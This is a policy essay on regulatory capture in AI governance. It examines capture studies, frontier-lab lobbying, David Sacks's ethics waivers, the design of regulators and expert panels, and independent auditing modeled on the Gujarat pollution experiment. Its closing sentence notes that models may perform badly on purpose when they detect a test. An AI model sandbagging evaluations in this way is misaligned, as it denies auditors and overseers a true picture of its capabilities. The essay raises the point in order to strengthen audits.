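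Most of the experts interviewed for the study did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. People who cite the study as proof of capture therefore claim more than those experts did.

Some of the answers are also out of date. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts important, but Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by AI investors, began 18 months later. One expert doubted that developers wanted rules to keep out competitors, because they had yet to make money from their products. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

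### What 100 news articles could show

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, developed a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They chose 75 of the articles for their publication dates, which fell around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They drew the other 25 at random from articles they had shared with one another in a private forum. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* mistakenly states that all 100 appeared around the four events.

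For the 75, they began with more than 24,000 search results, kept only Reuters articles, filtered them by title and took a sample from each period. The two sets gave very different results:

| | 25 articles the researchers had collected | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mechanism | 100% | 85% |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

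The researchers had collected articles about regulation and industry influence, so it is unsurprising that all 25 contained an example. The gap on lobbying is more informative, but it probably reflects where the articles came from much more than how much lobbying took place. A news agency reports summits, lawsuits and new laws, but seldom hears about a private meeting that persuaded an official to drop a clause.

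The count of 249 also depends heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then resolved their disagreements through discussion, which is reasonable, but another team might have reached a very different total.

Many of the 27 mechanisms also fall short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, sponsoring events and complaining about unfair treatment. The list also includes breaking an existing privacy law, which does not necessarily change the law. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or connect any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. Their list is useful for the fourth question in the test, but their call to treat capture as an emergency needs evidence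 on the third and fifth questions, and news articles rarely contain it.

### How often does business win?

Research on other industries gives a better idea of what to expect. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected issues in Washington. Policy on most of them had not changed after four years, and the side with more money was only slightly more likely to get its way. Whoever defended existing policy had a large advantage.

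A company that opposes new laws can easily seem more influential than it is. By CCIA's count, American states enacted only about 12% of the AI bills they considered in 2025. A company that opposed all of them would have got the outcome it wanted on about 88%, even if it did no lobbying. Its lobbyists deserve credit only for defeats that would not have happened without them.

Business has often lost legislative disputes in the EU. Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015) studied 70 legislative proposals and found that business groups were less successful than citizens' groups, especially when the two conflicted. One reason is that businesses were often defending existing law against a Commission and Parliament that wanted to change it.

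Such results depend partly on the starting point against which the final law is compared. Suppose 0 means no regulation, 100 means the strictest rule anyone wants, and no rule exists yet. The Commission proposes 80, and the final law is at 50. Firms that wanted 0 have lost a lot compared with having no rule, but they may also have persuaded legislators to weaken the proposal by 30 points. Their influence would have improved the law if the public interest required 50, but they may have captured part of it if the public interest required 80.

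Business seems to do better once a law has passed and an agency is filling in the details. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on about 30 US federal rules, most of which attracted little public attention. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted. The study could not rule out that some of the businesses had better arguments.

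These findings are compatible because opponents and journalists watch the fights over prominent bills, but few of them read the later drafts of a reporting form. For AI, the work of New York's new oversight office and Europe's standards committees therefore deserves at least as much attention as votes in Congress.

### Firms that ask for rules

The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 for alliances between sincere campaigners and people who profit from the same rule. Such alliances can affect which kind of rule politicians adopt. A high tax on alcohol might reduce drinking as much as a ban on Sunday sales, but it would not stop legal sellers from competing with bootleggers on Sundays.

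OpenAI's Sam Altman attracted this suspicion in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, though he said he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release models would be "disastrous". This reversal is some evidence that OpenAI had not wanted licensing mainly to keep out competitors, because competition was growing when it dropped the idea. But the government had also changed, and a company has little reason to keep asking for something that a new government will not provide.

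In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), including mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to develop the next one. His plan would also let the government block training or releases. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

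Congress has not adopted the plan, so the charge of capture is wrong as a description of what has happened. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the companies' warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders by October. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for the November proposals outside Anthropic. Sacks could still be right that the plan is an attempt at capture, and its details offer some evidence on that.

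**Would it spare small firms?** Sacks's best argument concerns a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The bill would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier models, and he warned that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports him. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about seven million hours to reach the threshold. At $2 per hour, a well-funded start-up could afford the $14 million cost. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, the cost would fall to about $2.3 million in five years.

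**Do rivals oppose it?** *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have designed the plan to hurt the other two. The plan could still suit all three at the expense of smaller companies, so the views of start-ups and developers of open models are more informative.

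Amodei's plan would bind its sponsor. Anthropic would have to admit evaluators, and the government could stop its training runs. The compulsory wait would also delay Anthropic, but the company would not necessarily lose its lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead of a rival and each company had to wait three months at the same stage, Anthropic would still be four months ahead afterwards. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and an equal delay suits the company in front better than the others. Anthropic would lose ground only to developers outside the law's reach, such as those in China.

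The plan therefore looks like a costly commitment with some commercial advantages, which fits both sincere concern and self-interest. Legislators do not need to decide which motive is stronger. They could keep the audits but exempt smaller firms through a revenue or spending threshold, as California did for most of the duties in SB 53. If Anthropic then fought to remove that exemption, Sacks's charge would be much more convincing.

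Sacks's position deserves the same scrutiny. He co-founded a venture capital firm, and such firms invest in the kind of company that a low threshold would burden. In September he told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rely on product liability instead of government approval. That would spare start-ups the cost of audits, but courts usually award damages only after someone has suffered harm.

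### Safety work as an argument against laws

A company can also use its safety work to resist regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that evaluations and alignment techniques, which aim to make models behave as intended, can direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. It quotes Anthropic's 2024 response to California's SB 1047, in which the company called the "nascency" of AI evaluation a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had told the US government that it should help "nascent" evaluation practices mature.

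Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety work is ineffective, and the companies' argument was reasonable, because a law that fixed the details of a test in 2024 might have required a useless one by 2026. But the same argument can justify delay for as long as the science keeps changing. It is weaker when a company tells customers that its tests show a model is safe and tells legislators that the same tests are too immature to require. A company that sincerely believes the tests are too immature should be able to say what progress would make a mandatory test acceptable, and then support one after that progress is made.

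### Advocates with rich donors

Groups other than companies can also capture regulation. Carpenter and Moss note that trade unions or activists may value something, such as safety, more than the public does, and push regulation too far towards it. Ball adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, all of whom could try to steer an AI regulator. A rule that a doctor must approve every answer from a medical chatbot might protect patients, doctors' incomes or both.

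Philanthropists have also paid for influence in AI policy. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said the network directed officials' attention towards catastrophic risks and away from present harms such as discrimination. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, so he had some financial interest in the outcome, which donors are usually assumed not to have.

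The answers to the five questions are mixed. The fellows had access, and later that month President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a policy that suited people worried about catastrophic risks. But ChatGPT and its successors had alarmed many officials who had never met a Horizon fellow, and the order also dealt with discrimination and privacy. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Donors may well have influenced the agenda, but anyone claiming capture would also have to show that the reporting requirement harmed the public.

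Researchers who study capture have donors too. Three members of Birhane's team work at a laboratory that receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative and Luminate, among others. These funders do not sell AI models, so their conflict of interest is smaller than a developer's. They may still prefer to fund researchers who already distrust large technology companies, which is a good reason to read the study's methods before its conclusions.

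### Two cases

The table applies the test to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 and to a possible federal law requiring outside audits of every model above 10²⁵ operations. The draft that Sacks criticised used the same threshold.

| | Moratorium on state laws | Audits above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | States should be able to prevent serious harm until federal rules do so. This would be wrong if state laws cost more than the harm they prevent | Auditors should examine the models that could contribute to a catastrophe, and few others |
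| What firms wanted | OpenAI and Google wanted to override state laws; Anthropic opposed the moratorium | Anthropic reportedly proposed the threshold; Sacks says it would damage start-ups |
| Movement towards firms | The House passed the moratorium, but the Senate removed it | None so far |
| Possible mechanism | Lobbying and written requests to the White House | Supplying legislators with a draft |
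| Other causes | Belief in a single national market; fear of falling behind China | The EU's AI Act already uses the same number |

The moratorium fails the test at the third question, because it never became law. Even the House vote is doubtful evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss are more reluctant to call deregulation capture when elected representatives approve it, since voters can punish those representatives. That check was weaker here, because the clause was a small part of a huge budget bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it.

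President Trump's executive order of December 2025 against state AI laws is a stronger candidate for capture. Singularity Weblog's *Above the Law* presents it as the same campaign by another route. Unlike the moratorium, the order changed policy in the direction several firms wanted, and it did so after the Senate had refused to. But Trump and his advisers already favoured light regulation. Evidence is missing on who first proposed the order's most unusual provision, which limits broadband money for some states. The case for capture would be much stronger if firms had suggested this limit in writing before the White House drafted the order, but if officials devised it themselves, the firms merely benefited from it.

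Lobbying to move the audit threshold in either direction could be evidence of capture, because a low threshold can burden start-ups and a high one can exempt dangerous models. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to raise the thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. The direction a firm pushes for is therefore not enough to show that it is seeking capture.

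The main question is whether the extra audits would be worth their cost. If an audit costs $1 million, it adds about 7% to the cost of a $14 million training run but only 0.1% to that of a $1 billion one. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, so that threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models. Some of those models might still be dangerous, and tests of their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons could show whether they are.

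If the tests found little danger and Congress adopted Anthropic's number anyway, with no exemption for small companies, the law would have moved away from the public interest. An investigator would then need to find out where the number came from. Congressional staff might have copied it from Anthropic's draft or from the AI Act, whose negotiators settled on it in 2023. Dated drafts and emails could show which, and legislators could make this easier to check by publishing any bill text that a company sends them.

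## Designing regulators and expert panels that firms cannot steer

Capture is hard to prove afterwards, so it makes sense to give firms few chances to steer a regulator. Legislators who set up an AI regulator have to decide what it is for, who pays for it, who appoints and dismisses its leaders, whom it hires, where its staff may work next, which contacts it must publish and what it can force companies to hand over. Each choice has drawbacks, and a weak rule in one area can undo the protection that several strong rules provide.

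### One agency should not both promote and police

The US Atomic Energy Commission is a classic example of a badly designed mandate. A 1954 law required it to promote civilian nuclear power while also licensing reactors and keeping them safe. In the early 1970s, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The commission held hearings that lasted more than a year, and experts from its own laboratories testified that they shared these doubts. Critics concluded that the commission had played down the problem because it wanted more reactors.

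In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. The oil crisis gave Congress another reason to act, since it wanted an agency to develop new sources of energy.

When one agency is responsible for both promoting an industry and regulating its safety, its head can settle conflicts between the two jobs in private. Every delay for safety also counts as a failure to promote the industry, and nobody sees the accident that the delay prevented. If each job belongs to a separate agency, the two are more likely to disagree in writing, where legislators and journalists can find out about it.

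Separation did not fully remove the old commission's promotional attitude. Many of its staff moved to the new regulator, and a presidential inquiry after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the attitude still influenced the regulator's work. Separation also makes two agencies compete for the same few specialists. A regulator with no interest in an industry's growth may ignore the technology's benefits, but legislators can require it to weigh those benefits without making it responsible for the industry's success.

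Several AI bodies both promote the industry and oversee it. The European Commission lists an innovation unit in its AI Office alongside the units for compliance and safety. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to test models for security risks, but also to be the industry's main contact in government and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI cannot punish anyone, so its conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's. The conflict would become serious if Congress gave CAISI enforcement powers without changing its mandate.

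### Taxes, fees or a levy

Tax funding frees a regulator from the companies it oversees but leaves it dependent on politicians. The AI Office hopes to hire about 40 contract staff in 2027, but the European Commission's advertisement, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), says the recruitment may be postponed or cancelled depending on the EU's budget negotiations.

Fees for each approval give a regulator steady income, but they can lead it to see companies as customers. Drug companies pay for much of the US Food and Drug Administration's review work in this way. Von Knebel reports in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that approvals have become faster and safety withdrawals have increased. The fees may not be to blame, because the law that introduced them also led to review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more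 likely to have safety problems later. An AI regulator could therefore charge fees, but should not promise a decision by a fixed date in return.

A levy is probably the best of the three. Every developer above a certain size would pay a share set by a formula, whether or not it needed an approval that year, and the legislature would set the total for several years at a time. A regulator with 160 employees at €150,000 each would cost €24 million a year. Split among ten developers, that is an average of €2.4 million each, about half of what Meta spent on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026. If three companies paid most of the levy, the budget would shrink whenever one of them left the market, so the treasury should guarantee the total.

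### Appointment, removal and political control

A minister with sole power to appoint a regulator's head can act quickly, and voters know whom to blame, but a company has to win over only one person. A commission with staggered terms is harder to capture. With five commissioners serving five-year terms, one of which ends each year, a new president would normally need about three years to appoint a majority. Laws often also allow a president to dismiss commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, but a poor commissioner can then stay for years.

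Such protection depends on politicians respecting it. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without cause, according to Hanson. The commission had been free of any duty to promote nuclear power for 50 years, but that did not protect its members from the White House.

Political control can replace industry control in AI too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision 18 days later. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes both steps as executive discretion without any statutory process. Neither Anthropic nor an independent regulator controlled the decision. A law could allow emergency orders but require written reasons, an expiry date and quick court review.

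An expert panel's membership matters as much as who appoints it. According to von Knebel, only four of the 52 members of the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists. One participant complained of "extreme industrial weight", and the group removed proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. Its guidelines still won praise around the world, but the industry members may have made the group less willing to rule anything out.

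### Unfilled posts

Specialists can earn far more at a developer than at a regulator. A separate pay scale for technical staff could narrow the gap, although it will annoy other civil servants and may still fall short of what companies pay.

The EU AI Office lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser when Transformer published *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It has since appointed an adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit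 that evaluates models.

Eight think tanks have asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030. In *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report on their letter, AI Founders expects the office to mostly respond to complaints until then instead of checking companies systematically. That would benefit a developer whose problems outsiders cannot see.

Regulators can fill posts faster by hiring from industry. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the British and American AI institutes made it a performance target to recruit people with experience at frontier companies. The EU's AI Office has hired from Google. These recruits know which questions to ask, but they may also share their former colleagues' outlook, so a regulator needs some senior staff who built their careers elsewhere.

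### The revolving door and cooling-off periods

The revolving door is the movement of people between jobs in an industry and government jobs regulating it. Evidence on its effects is mixed. Von Knebel cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, perhaps because toughness showed competence. But other research found that commissioners who later joined the industry became more supportive of it during their last year in office.

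A cooling-off period bars officials from certain jobs for a time after they leave. A broad ban can cost a specialist a lot of money. Suppose an engineer earns $200,000 a year at a regulator and could earn $700,000 at a developer. If a two-year ban forced her to take another $200,000 job after she left, she would lose $1 million. If she had worked at the regulator for four years, that would be $250,000 for each year of service, which is more than her salary, and many good candidates would refuse the job on those terms.

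US law permanently bars most federal officials from representing a company before the government in a specific case they worked on, and bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year. Otherwise, they may work for the company immediately. These rules do little to limit officials' careers, but they don't stop officials from going easy on a future employer. A reasonable compromise would be to make the few people who decide cases wait longer before joining such a company, with pay, and to require everyone else to report job talks as soon as they begin.

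Recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision because of a personal interest, deals with conflicts that already exist. It works well for an official who owns shares in one company, but badly for an adviser who has stakes in hundreds of companies and is responsible for policy on the whole industry.

### David Sacks's ethics waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was an unpaid "special government employee", a status for temporary advisers that let him keep working in private industry.

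Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances. The government can waive the rule if the official's interest is small enough that it is unlikely to affect their work. Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, received one waiver for cryptocurrency, dated 5 March 2025, and another for AI. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes the first, which covered matters "of general applicability" to the industry, such as a rule for all crypto companies, but not a contract with one of them.

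Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Fortune (2025). He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to The Public's Radio. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) reports that the waivers described the remaining holdings as "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

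Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. In a September 2025 letter, Democratic lawmakers and Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether Sacks had also exceeded the 130 days that a special government employee may serve, but they did not establish that he had (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025)).

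Sacks replied that the job had cost him money because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments. This is plausible, since special government employees, unlike most federal officials, cannot postpone the tax on investments they sell to avoid a conflict. Even if he lost money overall, he might still gain from a particular decision through the investments he kept.

He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver, which weakens this defence.

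Many small stakes can add up to a real conflict of interest. If an adviser has 400 investments in AI companies worth $125,000 each, or $50 million in all, and a federal policy raises the value of every AI company by 2%, each stake gains only $2,500 but the adviser gains $1 million. Spreading investments across industries protects against this because some industries lose when others gain. Sacks helped write the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which many AI investors wanted.

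None of this shows that money changed Sacks's advice. He might have opposed state AI laws just as strongly without owning anything. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, said he was more concerned about Sacks's judgement than about his conflicts of interest. Ethics rules can remove one reason to doubt an official's motives, although they cannot correct poor judgement.

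A better waiver system would assess an adviser's combined stakes in an industry and publish their approximate value. Each waiver would need approval from someone outside the White House and would expire after a few months. Congress could also let temporary advisers postpone the tax on stakes they are forced to sell, which would make it easier to require those sales.

### Meeting records and the power to demand information

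A regulator should publish who attended each meeting with a company, what they discussed and which papers the company supplied. Otherwise a rival or a consumer group cannot correct the company's misleading claims. The rule should also cover phone calls and messages, or the important conversations will move there. The regulator can withhold security details, but it rarely needs to hide the fact that a meeting took place.

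Records are more useful if they also show what the regulator did with the advice. Von Knebel describes two Peruvian regulators that publish a table of the comments they received, with reasons for accepting or rejecting them. Publication alone does not help people who lack the money to prepare evidence, so Canada's energy regulator pays some individuals and non-profit groups to prepare it for hearings.

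The power to demand information matters most, because without it a regulator depends on the goodwill of the companies it is judging. Several leading developers promised in 2023 to let governments test new models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet done so for the UK's AI institute. Access later improved, and the British and American institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But developers can withdraw voluntary access, which gives the testers a reason to soften their criticism.

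Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that refuse, so it no longer has to rely on their goodwill. It sent its first formal requests three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The office still needs enough specialists to understand the companies' answers.

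### Five public bodies compared

| | Legal basis | Budget | Who appoints | Conflict rules | Access to company information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Members must disclose interests but may work for AI companies | Voluntary |
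| EU scientific panel | AI Act and a 2025 regulation | The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests | European Commission | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence; public declarations | Can ask the AI Office to obtain information, but the office may refuse |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | EU budget | European Commission | EU staff rules | Can demand information and access |
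| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision in 2023, without a statute of its own | Taxes; £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of | Ministers and civil servants | Civil service rules | Voluntary agreements |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department decisions in 2023 and 2025 | Set by Congress; up to $10 million in 2024 | Commerce Department | Federal ethics law | Voluntary agreements |

The EU's scientific panel has the clearer conflict rules of the two panels. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for an AI provider during their two-year term if that could affect their independence, and it makes their declarations of interest public. The employment rule does not cover work before or after the term. An earlier draft would have excluded people with any conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary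 legislation* (2025). The narrower test makes recruitment easier in a field where many academics have taken company money, but it admits experts with other ties, such as a grant from a foundation that invests in developers.

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). With a full panel, 31 members can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and 20 can back a request for information from a developer. The office decides whether to pass that request on. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to refuse, but the panel's access depends on the Commission, which also wants European AI companies to grow.

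Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They cannot outvote the other 36, and they know things the others do not, but whoever drafts a passage has much of the influence on a panel. The founding resolution does not specify how members should draft reports or settle disagreements. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest but does not specify who must step aside or when.

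Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations when the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors but did not give amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of capture, but they recommend pooled donations and a standing committee that can order members to step aside. In September, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a developer's donor is weaker than a job with the developer, but published declarations would let readers judge each case.

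Governments can bias such a panel too. Ukraine objected to a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. One important protection is that the panel's findings need no UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

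### Article 5.3 of the tobacco treaty

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco-control treaty is the strictest international model for keeping an industry at a distance. Fooks et al. (2017) describe it as the first provision of its kind. The article is a single sentence, and the explanations of its parts below draw on the WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013).

| Words of Article 5.3 | What they do | A possible AI equivalent |
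|---|---|---|
| "setting and implementing" | Cover enforcement as well as lawmaking | Technical standards and guidance, as well as bills |
| "public health policies with respect to tobacco control" | Limit the duty to one field | Rules on frontier safety, but not every policy that involves AI |
| "Parties shall act to protect" | Create a duty for governments, including every branch that affects the policy | Ministries that buy or promote AI, as well as regulators |
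| "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry" | Cover state-owned companies and, under the guidelines, groups working for the industry | Developers, their investors and trade associations |
| "in accordance with national law" | Leave constitutional rights in place | The US right to petition the government |

The treaty's members adopted the guidelines in 2008 to explain how to carry out this duty. Governments should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and in public if possible. They should refuse partnerships, voluntary agreements and draft laws from the industry. Officials should sell their tobacco interests, and people who work for the industry should not sit on bodies that set health policy. Governments should also require companies to report on their business and lobbying, punish false information, and give the industry no subsidies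 or tax breaks. The guidelines are weaker than the article, but the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) argues that members must take them into account to fulfil the treaty in good faith. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

Several current arrangements in AI would break these rules. The UN panel would lose four members, and Sacks would have had to sell his remaining AI investments. The British and American institutes would have to give up their voluntary testing agreements.

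Birhane and colleagues want governments to learn from tobacco control and adopt binding rules on their contact with AI companies. The best argument for this is that regulators can still learn what they need to know under Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco control treaty. It allows necessary contact, and under it, governments should require companies to provide information rather than request it.

The best argument against copying the article is that its first principle does not fit AI. The guidelines are based on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the tobacco industry and public health, because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended. AI models, by contrast, can help find diseases or repair insecure software, and developers and the public both want to prevent many of the same accidents. Some of the tobacco rules could reduce safety if applied to AI. Under the guidelines,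 governments should stop tobacco companies from publicising activities they describe as socially responsible. A similar rule for AI might discourage developers from publishing research on their own models' dangers.

Governments could adopt the rules on divestment, panel membership and public meetings without accepting that principle. The rule against voluntary agreements should come later, once a regulator can compel the same access by law, as the AI Office already can. If the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI gave up its agreements today, developers could stop letting it test their models.

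## Making outside audits of AI developers independent

An auditor whom a company chooses and pays has a reason to go easy on it. Suppose an auditor has five clients that each pay $2 million a year. If a damning report cuts the chance that one of them renews its contract from 100% to 50%, the auditor loses an average of $1 million a year, or 10% of its income. The auditor loses nothing by missing a danger unless a disaster later exposes the mistake.

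An auditor that also sells other services to its client is even less independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking work it had helped design, and could lose more than its audit fee if it upset Enron.

Dependence on developers for access to unreleased models creates similar pressure, even on a charity that refuses all company money.

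### An experiment with factory inspectors

The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

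The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
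- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Where plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

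Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit.

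The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

### Which parts would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since a levy on developers could fund both audits and a regulator. Random assignment is harder because there are few evaluators to choose from, and many specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception by AI models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI at the start of 2026. But even a random draw among three qualified biology teams would stop a developer from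 picking the most lenient one. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to get to know a client, as an AI auditor would.

Re-checking would need more changes. An engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again ten days later, but by then an AI developer may have altered its model. The developer would have to keep an unchanged copy for a second team to test. That team could repeat a test of whether the model can break into a computer network, but it could not so easily check a judgement that the company's managers take safety seriously.

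A bonus for agreeing with the second team could also discourage good work. An evaluator that discovered a rare danger might look inaccurate because the other team had missed it. A safer scheme would base the accuracy bonus on measurements that anyone can repeat, and pay separately for newly discovered dangers that others confirm.

The Gujarat plants knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls that day. A developer that knows which accounts belong to its evaluators could likewise watch those accounts more closely than ordinary customers' accounts. Tests of how well a company detects misuse should therefore include some from accounts the company cannot recognise. Models may also perform badly on purpose when they detect a test.

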